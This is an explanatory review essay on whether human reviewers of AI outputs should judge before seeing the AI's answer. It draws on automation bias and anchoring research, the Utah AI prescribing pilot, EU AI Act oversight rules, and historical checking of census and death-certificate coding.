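# Automation bias and anchoring in human review of AI outputs: does it matter whether the reviewer judges first?

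## What the question is, and the three ways to arrange a review

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced, usually before anyone acts on it. Radiologists check software's readings of scans, clerks check the codes a program has put on survey forms, and programmers check code that a model wrote. Even skilled reviewers can make mistakes. People sometimes give an automated output more weight than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. People's judgements can also shift toward an answer they saw earlier, which psychologists call anchoring. Both effects raise the question of whether reviewers should see the AI's answer from the start or only after recording their own judgement.

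The question arises, for example, in Utah, where Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on October 5, 2026 in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Adults upload photographs of their faces, and the system recommends a topical treatment. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, described the checks in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. For the first 100 patients, physicians review the recommendation before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, they review it after the AI has issued the prescription, and after that the oversight loosens further.

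Accounts of the review stages differ. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists approval of every prescription by two independent physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews after the fact in the second, and monthly audits of at least 10 percent of the volume in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The regulator allows the system to leave the first stage only if physicians and the AI agree in at least 95 percent of cases and the system has not missed any rule that excludes a patient, such as those for pregnancy or severe acne.

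None of these accounts makes clear whether the physician forms a view of the patient's skin before reading the AI's choice, and the meaning of the 95 percent depends on it. If the physician studies the photographs, writes down a treatment and only then compares, the agreement rate measures how often the system's choice matches an independent medical opinion. If the physician opens a screen with the treatment already filled in and approves it, the rate reflects both the quality of the system and the physician's readiness to go along with it, and the two can't be separated from the figure alone. The same problem applies to Nolla's own statistic, repeated by ASCO AI in Oncology, that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. A blind comparison, however, could make a good system look worse than it is, because mild acne often has more than one reasonable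 treatment and two competent physicians choosing independently will sometimes differ.

### One chest X-ray, three orders

Suppose a hospital runs software on its chest X-rays, and on one film the software draws a box near the top of the right lung and labels it "nodule". The label is wrong. The shadow in the box is the end of the first rib, where bone meets cartilage, which is often mistaken for a nodule. The software has also missed a real nodule on the same film, which is small and half hidden behind the heart.

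In AI-first review, the reviewer sees the AI output before or while forming a judgement. The radiologist opens the film with the box already on it, decides whether she agrees with the box, looks over the rest of the film and signs a report. Ordinary checking after the fact is also AI-first, because the reviewer starts from an existing answer. The hospital's only record is the signed report, so if the radiologist reports a nodule at the top of the lung, nobody can find out later whether she would have reported it without the box.

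In human-first review, the radiologist starts with a film that has no software marks on it. She writes down what she finds, say "no nodule", and saves it. The software's box then appears, and she may revise her report or leave it. She has now looked at the top of the right lung once with nothing to suggest what she should see there. The hospital also has two records instead of one, so it can count how often she changed her mind after seeing the box and check whether the changes were for the better. This arrangement adds a step to every film. It also doesn't help her find the nodule behind the heart if she missed it on her first look, because the software missed it too.

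In independent review, the radiologist never sees the software's output. She reads the film and reports, the software produces its label, and someone then compares the two. The hospital accepts the result if they match and needs a rule for settling the disagreement if they don't. That rule is a large part of the design. If a second radiologist opens the film with both answers on the screen and knows which one came from the software, the second reading is AI-first review again. Independent review also requires a full human reading of every film, plus further work on each disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for buying the software, saving readers' time.

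Much of the appeal of the human-first order comes from a familiar picture of good practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts two kinds of clinician. One forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. The other anchors on the output and defers to it when they disagree. This contrast is a plausible framework rather than an empirical finding. Sánchez calls the two patterns poles of a continuum, and no study in the review had estimated their effect on patients. The contrast also concerns a habit of mind, and a hospital changes only the procedure when it withholds the AI's output until the radiologist has filed a first report. A radiologist who knows the output will appear next can type "no nodule" in two seconds and satisfy the procedure without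 having the habit.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in work on how pilots use automated cockpit aids. They worried that a pilot might rely on the aid's message instead of reading the instruments. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the idea on volunteers in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, and others had only the gauges. The volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

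The volunteers with the aid made two kinds of error, still called omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, which the 1999 volunteers did even when other, entirely reliable indicators that they could see contradicted the aid. A radiologist could make both errors on the same X-ray. Reporting the rib end as a nodule because of the box would be a commission error, and passing over the space behind the heart because there is no box there would be an omission error.

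In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, they worked under time pressure on half of the patches. Commission errors, in which an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice from the AI, occurred at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger. Part of the 7 percent may be ordinary variation, because people who estimate a percentage twice, two weeks apart, rarely give the same number both times, and the experiment had no second round without the AI for comparison.

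The idea of anchoring comes instead from the psychology of judgement under uncertainty. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. The number influenced people's estimates even though it was irrelevant to the question and they had watched it come from a wheel.

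Automation bias occurs when a person accepts an answer because they trust the machine that gave it. Anchoring depends on timing, since the person's own estimate starts from whatever value they saw first, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or a wheel of fortune. A number from the wheel can anchor an estimate about the United Nations even though nobody trusts the wheel as a source. Rosbach and colleagues point out that some researchers class anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias, and in a working hospital the two will usually occur together. They still need different remedies, because withholding the AI's answer for a minute can weaken an anchor but gives the reviewer no new reason to doubt the AI when the answer appears.

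So a study can show either bias without the other. The wheel produced anchoring without automation bias. The reverse happens when a radiologist in human-first review writes "no nodule", sees the software's box, reasons that the software is usually right, and changes her report. She trusted the software too much, but its answer cannot have anchored her first reading, because she had not seen it yet. If anything, the anchor was her own written answer, which she overcame. Omission errors can also occur without anchoring. A reviewer who skims the unmarked parts of a film is relying on the software, but no early value is pulling her judgement. She may skim before she has seen any output, because she knows a check is coming, and the human-first order does not prevent that kind of reliance.

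To measure the effect of trust, an experimenter should keep the timing of the advice fixed and vary its stated source; to measure the effect of an early answer, they should keep the source fixed and vary when the answer appears. The pathology experiment did neither. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and they interpreted this as anchoring. But an expert who trusted the AI, or who sensibly averaged two imperfect estimates, would have produced much the same pattern.

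### Automation bias in European law

Institutions have, or will soon have, a legal reason to care about this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include recruitment and credit-scoring software and many medical devices. The article mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation.

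The duty does not apply yet. It was to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed it. The oversight rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. Lawyers at Paul Weiss include medical devices in that group, so the later date would normally apply to software that labels chest X-rays. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them after the relevant date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). However, providers and public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to make systems intended for public authorities comply.

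Even then, the article does not prescribe an order of review. It requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to deliver the system to the deployer (the organisation that uses it) in a way that makes awareness of automation bias possible. A hospital could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual and still open every film with the AI's box already on it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, argues that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The order of review involves both of those causes, because it depends partly on the screen's design and partly on local working practice.

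The article comes closest to setting a review procedure in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. No one may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum cases where the law considers it disproportionate. "Separately" most naturally means that the two people check the match independently of each other. Both can still start from the match the system has proposed, which would make both checks AI-first reviews.

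### Final accuracy and errors caught

Whether one order is better than another depends on what is measured. One measure is final accuracy, the share of cases in which the decision after review is right. The other is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches. These two measures don't necessarily rise and fall together.

Take a yes-or-no label, and let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let *c* be the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer catches, and *u* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

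final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

A low *c* is overreliance (accepting AI output that is wrong), and a high *u* is underreliance (rejecting AI output that is right). In an invented example, two hospitals each review 1,000 films with software that is right on 950 of them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, out of 50 | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) |
| Right AI answers overturned, out of 950 | 5 | 60 |
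| Final decisions right, out of 1,000 | 955 (95.5%) | 920 (92.0%) |

Hospital B's reviewers catch three times as many of the software's errors as Hospital A's, but make worse decisions overall. They are more sceptical, and because the software is right 19 times out of 20, scepticism has many more chances to do harm than good. Catching 20 more errors would have improved Hospital B's overall results only if its reviewers had wrongly reversed fewer than 20 additional right answers. Changing the order of review could plausibly push reviewers from A's pattern towards B's, so improved error-catching is little evidence of better decisions unless we also know how many right answers the reviewers reversed.

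Real studies also show that AI can improve reviewers' overall accuracy while misleading them when it is wrong. The pathologists did better overall with the AI than without it, but in the same sessions some of them gave up correct answers for its wrong ones. Sánchez found a similar pattern across studies of breast screening. In a large randomised trial, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, while in smaller reading experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These findings are compatible because the trial counted results over everyone screened, most of whom the software presumably handled well, while the experiments looked at the cases where it failed.

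The more accurate the AI, the harder it is to judge from final accuracy whether a reviewer catches its errors. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who catches every error raises final accuracy to 100%, while one who approves everything unread leaves it at 99%. A trial would need a great many cases to distinguish these two reviewers by accuracy alone.

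## Why order might matter, and how influence is measured

Psychologists and economists have described several ways that seeing the AI's answer early could change a reviewer's decision. Most count against AI-first review. The main argument against human-first review is that people who already hold an opinion tend to ignore good advice.

### Anchoring and selective search

According to the anchoring account, a reviewer who sees the AI's output first starts from it, adjusts as she notices reasons to, and stops too soon. AI-first review should therefore move her final answer toward the AI's output, right or wrong. Human-first review should keep the AI from influencing her first estimate, but she then starts from that estimate and may be slow to revise it.

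This account suits numbers better than labels, because there is no halfway point between "nodule" and "no nodule". *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) raised this problem with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers used an AI's prediction to judge whether students would pass a class. The experimenters could observe only whether a worker disagreed with the AI, so they could not tell whether she adjusted too little from its answer or deferred to it unless she saw a clear reason not to.

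Seeing a numerical answer early can push people's estimates away from it as well as pull them toward it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who judged before receiving advice with people who received it first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes the task in two of the experiments as guessing a stranger's age from a photograph. Some participants got good advice, the median guess of a separate group of people. Those who saw it before judging trusted it less and moved away from it, which Rader and colleagues called a "push-away" effect. Others got extreme advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60, and it pulled the guesses of those who saw it first toward it. People who judged first were more accurate, though both orders beat having no advice. Insufficient adjustment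 from the early number explains only part of the harm from seeing advice first in this task.

Selective search differs because it affects the evidence a reviewer collects as well as the answer she draws from it. A radiologist who has read the AI's answer, "nodule", may look for a rounded edge, find one, and never ask whether the shadow is the end of a rib. AI-first review should produce confident errors that a second look doesn't correct, since the evidence is one-sided. Human-first review lets her search before she has an answer to confirm, but once she has written "no nodule", she may start looking for evidence to support that answer.

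The evidence on search is mixed. Rader and colleagues found that people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional cues. Seeing an answer early can apparently prompt scrutiny as well as prevent it, at least when the answer comes from a stranger the reader has no particular reason to trust.

### Saving effort

Checking is work, and a reviewer with an answer already in front of her may decide that the work isn't worth doing. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets this out as a choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the case oneself. Let *m* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the reviewer would be right if she did the work. A right decision earns her *g*, a wrong one costs her *l*, and the effort costs *e*. Accepting is worth *gm* − *l*(1 − *m*) on average, and solving the case is worth *gh* − *l*(1 − *h*)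 − *e*. She therefore accepts whenever

*m* ≥ *h* − *e*/(*g* + *l*).

If a right decision scores 1, a wrong one scores -1 and the effort subtracts 0.2, the last term is 0.1. A reviewer who would be right 90 percent of the time then accepts any AI that is right at least 80 percent of the time, even when she knows she is the better judge. Human-first review helps only if it makes her do the work before the AI's answer appears, because the effort is then already spent and *e* drops out of the choice. If she just types a token first answer, the calculation is the same as before.

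In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) examined whether this kind of economising makes decisions worse than they would be with no AI. They studied a decision-maker who receives advice, updates her beliefs correctly and then chooses how much effort to put into gathering more information. Only the quality of her decision counted, with no credit for effort saved. They proved that when there are only two possible truths, such as nodule or no nodule, advice never lowers decision quality on average.

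Advice can lead to worse decisions when there are three possible truths. For example, a doctor may be deciding whether to treat a patient who could have a mild condition, a severe one, or one for which treatment is harmful. Without advice, the doctor is unsure enough to seek diagnostic information. Advice can make her sure enough not to seek it, even though that information would still have improved her choice of treatment. With four possible truths, advice can also divert her attention from the distinctions with the highest stakes. Whenever advice can be harmful, making it more informative can worsen decisions before improving them.

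The two-truths result offers only limited reassurance about review, because it compares advice with no advice and doesn't compare different orders of review. It also assumes that the reviewer minds a wrong decision exactly as much as the hospital does.

### Holding on to one's own answer

Researchers who study advice-taking have long reported the opposite problem, called egocentric discounting, in which people who have their own opinion give too little weight to other people's. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group gave an estimate for each food and then saw five estimates from other people. The other group saw only a letter, such as "D", in place of each food's name, with six estimates from people who had known the name.

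The group that did not know the food did better, with an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food and had answered first. Those students kept their first estimate unchanged in 52.5 percent of cases. A plain average of the six available estimates would have reduced the error to about 55 calories.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's second study is evidence against the commitment explanation, which is that people defend an answer once they have put it on record. That explanation would make the recording step in human-first review the source of the harm. Nobody in the study recorded a first estimate, but the students who knew the name of the food still did worse, by 76 to 66. The researchers also doubted that anchoring was responsible, since these students had no explicit first estimate to start from. They preferred a third explanation, that people know the reasons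 behind their own view but not the reasons behind anyone else's, so their own looks better supported. If that is right, discounting begins when the reviewer looks at the case, and it would affect AI-first review too.

Commitment may still matter more in a hospital than it did in the laboratory. The students answered neutral questions alone at a computer and were paid for accurate answers. A radiologist saves her first report under her own name, and a manager may later count how often she changed her mind.

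Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's third study comes closest to supporting AI-first review. Some students made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned the name of the food and could revise. Their final estimates had an average error of 66, compared with 78 for students who had known the name throughout. But each student had five people's estimates to combine, and the errors in independent estimates tend to cancel out, which can't happen when a reviewer has only one AI output.

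### Models of AI-first and specialist-first pathways

Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, built a formal model in which the order of two diagnoses changes the final one. The first diagnosis is the anchor, and the specialist makes the final decision. Suppose the AI's diagnosis is "ill" and the specialist's is "healthy". Either the patient is healthy and the AI raised a false alarm, or the patient is ill and the specialist missed it. If the explanation that supports the second diagnosis is at least as likely as the other, the specialist always chooses the second diagnosis. If it is less likely, the specialist chooses the second diagnosis with a probability equal to that explanation's probability divided by the other's.

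When an AI calls a patient ill and a specialist calls the same patient healthy, the final diagnosis can depend on who judges first. In one example, 10 percent of patients are ill, the AI clears 90 percent of healthy people, and the specialist detects 80 percent of ill ones. The probability that a patient is healthy and the AI raises a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that a patient is ill and the specialist misses it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. When the AI goes first, the specialist's "healthy" always becomes the final diagnosis. When the specialist goes first, the AI's "ill" becomes the final diagnosis with probability 0.02/0.09, or about 22 percent of the time.

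Dai and Singh's model is an odd model of anchoring, because anchoring ordinarily means giving the first value too much weight, and their model never does that. A specialist who simply chose the more likely diagnosis would conclude "healthy" in both orders. The specialist in the model departs from this by favouring the second diagnosis. The same bias holds throughout the model, because a stronger second diagnosis always wins and a weaker one sometimes does.

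Their AI-first pathway, which they call the gatekeeper arrangement, also differs from AI-first review because the specialist sees only patients whom the AI flags. The table applies their formulas to invented figures. The AI detects 90 percent of ill patients and clears 90 percent of healthy ones, and the specialist detects 80 percent and clears 90 percent.

| Per 1,000 patients | Missed, if 10% are ill | False alarms, if 10% are ill | Missed, if 50% are ill | False alarms, if 50% are ill |
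|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 20 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| AI first, as gatekeeper | 28 | 9 | 95 | 28 |
| Specialist first, AI as second opinion | 24 | 27 | 50 | 50 |

The AI cleared ten of the 28 patients missed in the low-risk group, so no specialist saw them. But false alarms fall from 90 to 9. Dai and Singh concluded that the gatekeeper generally suits low-risk patients and the second opinion suits high-risk ones, for whom a missed diagnosis matters most. For some patients in between, they found it better not to use the AI.

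*When Should AI Follow?* (2025) also found a benefit to putting informed human judgement first, but in a simulation where the person narrows down where a machine should search rather than reviewing its output. In a test on company mergers, the expert-first version did better than the other versions compared but worse than a naive forecast.

### The weight of advice

To test any of this, researchers have to measure how far the advice moved someone. The usual method is the judge-advisor design, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A person (the "judge") gives an estimate, receives advice and gives a final estimate. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, introduced the standard measure, the weight of advice:

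weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, then sees the AI's figure of 70 percent and settles on 55, she has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30 percent of the way toward advice on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI, in which the average weight was about 0.54. We can't tell from these averages why people moved. Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, seemingly because they were reluctant to reject help outright. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share the responsibility for a mistake.

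Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. This will happen often when the AI and the reviewer are both good, and dropping those cases discards any effect of agreement. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) pointed out that people revise their confidence as well as their best guess. Their experiments showed that advice that agrees with a first opinion can make overconfidence worse. In human-first review, a reviewer who sees that the AI gave the same answer she did may stop checking, and weight of advice can't measure that effect.

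Values can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the pathologist goes from 40 to 80 after advice of 70, her weight is 1.33, and if she goes down to 30, it is −0.33. Researchers often clip such values to 1 and 0, as Rosbach and colleagues note, which hides people who react against the advice. When the advice is close to the first estimate, even a small change can produce a large weight. Someone who starts at 69, sees 70 and ends at 72 has a weight of 3. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension portfolios, participants often made further changes that the AI had not recommended, and a single weight leaves those out.

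For yes/no answers, researchers count how often people switch, since there is no distance to measure. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), for example, participants predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw one or more AI predictions with explanations and made a final decision.

All these measures need a recorded first answer, which AI-first review doesn't produce. Asking for one would turn the procedure into human-first review, so researchers have to compare groups instead. They can randomly assign people to see the AI's output from the start, after making their own judgement, or never, and then compare final answers on the same cases. They can also show some people a high value and others a low one, as Tversky and Kahneman did with a wheel of fortune. The wheel's two stopping points were 55 apart and the median estimates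 were 20 apart, so the wheel moved estimates by 20/55, or 0.36, of the distance. That figure could result from everyone moving by about a third or from a third of the people copying the number.

### When following advice is a bias

A positive weight on advice is not yet a bias, because a rational person also moves toward accurate advice. If two estimates have independent errors and neither runs systematically high or low, the best weight on the advice is

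*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²),

where *s* is the typical size of the reviewer's error and *t* that of the AI's (strictly, their standard deviations). When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the pathologist is typically off by 20 points and the AI by 10, it is 400/500, or 0.8. By that standard the pathologist who moved from 40 to 55 gave the AI too little weight.

Collins makes the same argument about the student experiment. Rastogi and colleagues told workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched that figure. They then cut its accuracy to 58 percent by reversing some of its predictions. Workers made mistakes when they followed the AI, but they had good reason to follow it. Collins also observes that, in a second experiment, arrangements that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones,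 so overall performance hardly changed.

Any influence from an irrelevant number, like the wheel's, is a bias. When an AI's output is informative, some influence is justified, so the evidence of bias has to be less direct. One sign would be that reviewers lean as heavily on an AI that is right 60 percent of the time as on one that is right 90 percent of the time, even when they know the figures. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* cites research in which the weight people gave an algorithm's forecast depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own.

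Another sign is that wrong advice influences the reviewer as much as right advice. Even a perfectly rational reviewer will follow some bad advice, because reviewers can't know in advance which outputs are wrong. But the radiologist can see the film, and on some films the evidence against the software's label is plain. If she accepts those wrong labels as readily as right ones, she isn't using what she can see. For this reason, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats reliance on good output and reliance on bad output as separate quantities, both of which a study has to measure.

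*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people switched to the AI's answer in ten datasets of yes/no decisions, ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched in 34 percent of cases where the AI was right and in 20 percent of cases where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad, but not well. They were also reluctant to take either kind, which lowered their accuracy because the AI was right more often than they were.

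People can also give an AI too much credit by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the film, and the radiologist's reading raises it to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The software's output is also 80 percent, based on the same shadow. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and becomes 94 percent sure. The right figure is still 80 percent, so if her threshold for recommending a biopsy is 90 percent, she will recommend one that the evidence doesn't justify. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled this error in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, after Agarwal and colleagues had reported it among radiologists. In their model, when the person's and the AI's information overlap moderately, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a much stronger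 one improves them. When the overlap is large, the assisted person is never the best choice.

Varying the order of review is another way to test for influence. A film and a software label carry the same information whichever the radiologist sees first, so if she weighed evidence perfectly and effortlessly, the order would not change her final answer. If randomly assigned groups see them in different orders and reach different decisions, something besides the evidence has affected those decisions. The cause could be saved effort rather than bias, and the difference alone doesn't show which group decided better.

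### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 yes/no cases. The AI is right in 900 of them. The reviewer alone would be right in 80 percent, and her errors are independent of the AI's.

In independent review, she contests 80 of the AI's 100 errors. She also contests 180 of its 900 correct outputs, because she is wrong about a fifth of those cases. If her answer stands whenever the two disagree, the final decisions are all her own, and 800 of them are correct (720 + 80).

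Suppose that seeing the output first removes 60 percent of these disagreements, regardless of who is right. She then contests 32 errors and 72 right outputs, which leaves 900 − 72 + 32 = 860 right decisions. Accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, but she catches only 32 AI errors instead of 80.

| | AI errors caught, out of 100 | Right outputs overturned, out of 900 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
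| Independent review, reviewer's answer stands | 80 | 180 | 80% |
| AI-first review, 60% of disagreements gone | 32 | 72 | 86% |
| Human-first review, switching at the rates Berger and colleagues found | 64 | 119 | 84.5% |
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The human-first row uses the 34 and 20 percent switching rates, which come from other tasks with less accurate AIs, so it is only an illustration. In this row, the reviewer catches twice as many errors as in AI-first review but is slightly less accurate overall.

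The reviewer's accuracy rises as she defers to the AI more often, because the AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements. If she defers without regard to who is right, each additional deferral helps on average, until she approves everything and scores 90 percent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the appropriate level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which a rational decision-maker would side with the AI. A reviewer who cannot tell the 80 disagreements where the AI is wrong from the 180 where it is right should side with it in all 260. Judged by accuracy, then, the AI-first reviewer in this example relies on the AI too little, although she lets 68 of its errors through. To do better than the AI alone, she would have to overturn more wrong outputs than right ones.

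It is doubtful that the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, since a shadow that misleads the software may well mislead her too. Suppose she is still right in 80 percent of cases overall, but in only 50 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. She must then be right in 750 of the other 900. In independent review she now contests 50 errors and 150 right outputs, and in AI-first review 20 errors and 60 right outputs. Final accuracy is still 80 percent in independent review and 86 percent in AI-first review, but the number of AI errors caught falls from 80 to 50 in the first and from 32 to 20 in the second.

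The correlation between human and AI errors does affect accuracy if someone else settles the disagreements. Berger and colleagues propose that a second person judge each disputed case independently and break the tie. If errors are independent and the second reviewer is as good as the first, accuracy reaches 92.8 percent, compared with 90 percent for the AI alone, but this requires 260 extra readings. If both reviewers tend to fail where the AI fails, as in the correlated version, they overturn 25 wrong outputs and 25 right ones, so accuracy stays at 90 percent. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers backed the AI in 71 percent of disagreements where it was right but opposed it in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong, which suggests that human and AI errors often coincide.

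## Checking codes and labels: statistical offices and data annotation

Government statisticians faced this problem decades before modern AI. People write "dentist" on a census form or "pneumonia" on a death certificate, and a clerk must assign each answer a number from a long list before anyone can count it. Statisticians call this coding. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reported that error rates of 10 to 20 percent were not uncommon for occupation and industry. Offices therefore paid other clerks to check the codes, and had to decide whether the checkers should see the first clerk's code.

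Lyberg defined the two arrangements, which George Minton, a statistician at the US Bureau of the Census, had discussed in 1969. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's code and either keeps or changes it. In independent verification, one or more other coders code the same record without seeing that code. Someone then compares the results, and a rule, usually a majority vote, determines the final code.

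Dependent verification is like AI-first review, except that a clerk, not an AI, assigns the original code. Independent verification corresponds to independent review. The offices discussed here did not test the human-first order.

### Death certificates in the United States

In the 1970s, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) coded the medical conditions on almost 2 million death certificates a year. About 26 coders did the work, in lots of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, set out how the center checked each lot:

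1. A production coder codes every certificate in the lot.
2. Two other coders each code the same 10 percent sample of the lot, without seeing anyone else's codes.
3. A computer compares the three sets. If at least two coders put the same code in the same place, that code counts as correct, and the third coder gets an error unless she entered it elsewhere on the same line. If all three disagree, all three get an error.
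4. The computer divides each coder's errors by the number of codes in the agreed set. If the production coder's error rate is 5 percent or less, the lot passes as it stands. If it is higher, a fourth coder recodes the whole lot.

A lot that passes keeps whatever errors it has. The scheme measures the quality of the work and doesn't correct individual codes.

The center introduced this scheme for the 1970 data year in place of dependent checking. Studies of other kinds of data had shown that dependent checkers leaned towards the original coder's work, so the error rates they reported were too low. The center's own error rates later fit this finding. It went back to dependent checking for the 1973 data to save time, and estimated an error rate of 2.5 percent. When it resumed independent checking for the 1974 data, the estimate rose to 3.2 percent, although the staff and the instructions were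 virtually the same.

The 1973 checkers had probably let errors through, since the coders were unlikely to have become worse in a year. The checkers had good reason to work quickly, because the center paid cash awards for high output, hardly anyone reviewed their decisions, and they had to retype a record only if they changed it.

### How close each method came to the true error rate

Harris and French compared the methods on 8,973 certificates from 30 lots. The three original coders had already coded each certificate. The researchers added a dependent checker, who saw the production coder's work, and two experts. One expert saw the work of two earlier coders, and the other saw nobody's. This second expert's codes, adjusted for her apparent mistakes, were the best available estimate of the truth.

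| Method | Production coders' error rate |
|---|---|
| Best estimate of the true rate | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, majority vote | 3.75% |
| Dependent checking | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, expert settles differences | 3.05% |

All three methods gave too low a figure. The last one did worst because the expert looked only at disagreements. If both coders made the same mistake, nobody examined it. A hospital that compares a radiologist's reading with an AI's and sends only the mismatches to a second radiologist would also miss any mistake the two readings shared.

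Dependent checking gave a raw error rate of 4.24 percent, almost exactly the true rate, but this surprisingly good result was partly luck. The checkers found 811 of the production coders' 1,180 errors and missed 369, but they also marked 357 correct codes as wrong, which nearly made up the difference. Harris and French lowered the figure to 3.67 percent to allow for ambiguous cases, in which checkers under the 1973 rules could have changed a code without counting it as an error.

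These checkers missed 31 percent of the errors even though they were among the best coders in the unit, knew that researchers would study their work, and had no production targets. Harris and French doubted that an office could maintain such good conditions in daily work without losing the savings that make dependent checking attractive.

The study also tests the effect of seeing someone else's answer more directly, because the same six experts took both expert roles on different lots. After the researchers removed charges that appeared to be mistaken, the experts put the error rate at 3.60 percent when they could see other coders' work and 4.27 percent when they could not. They therefore found fewer real errors when they could see earlier answers, but they also made fewer false charges (140 compared with 303). Part of the difference in false charges is an artefact, because the researchers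 identified them partly by comparing the experts' answers with those of the same coders whose work had been visible.

Majority voting is less reliable when the coders disagree. Harris reported in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* that the code was right 98.5 percent of the time when all three coders agreed on it, but slightly less than 80 percent of the time when only two did. Lyberg gave an example of how a good coder can lose such a vote. The instructions say to code diagnosis X as 111, but a later instruction says to change 111 to 123 if diagnosis Y is also present. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will outvote the one who read both.

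### Easy items and hard items

In 1967 Statistics Sweden evaluated the dependent checking in its 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms, and Lyberg compared their majority code with the census codes before and after checking.

| Item, in one part of the sample | Errors before checking | Errors after checking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household (one digit) | 19 of 1,147 | 9 | 53% |
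| Industry (three digits) | 80 of 548 | 53 | 34% |

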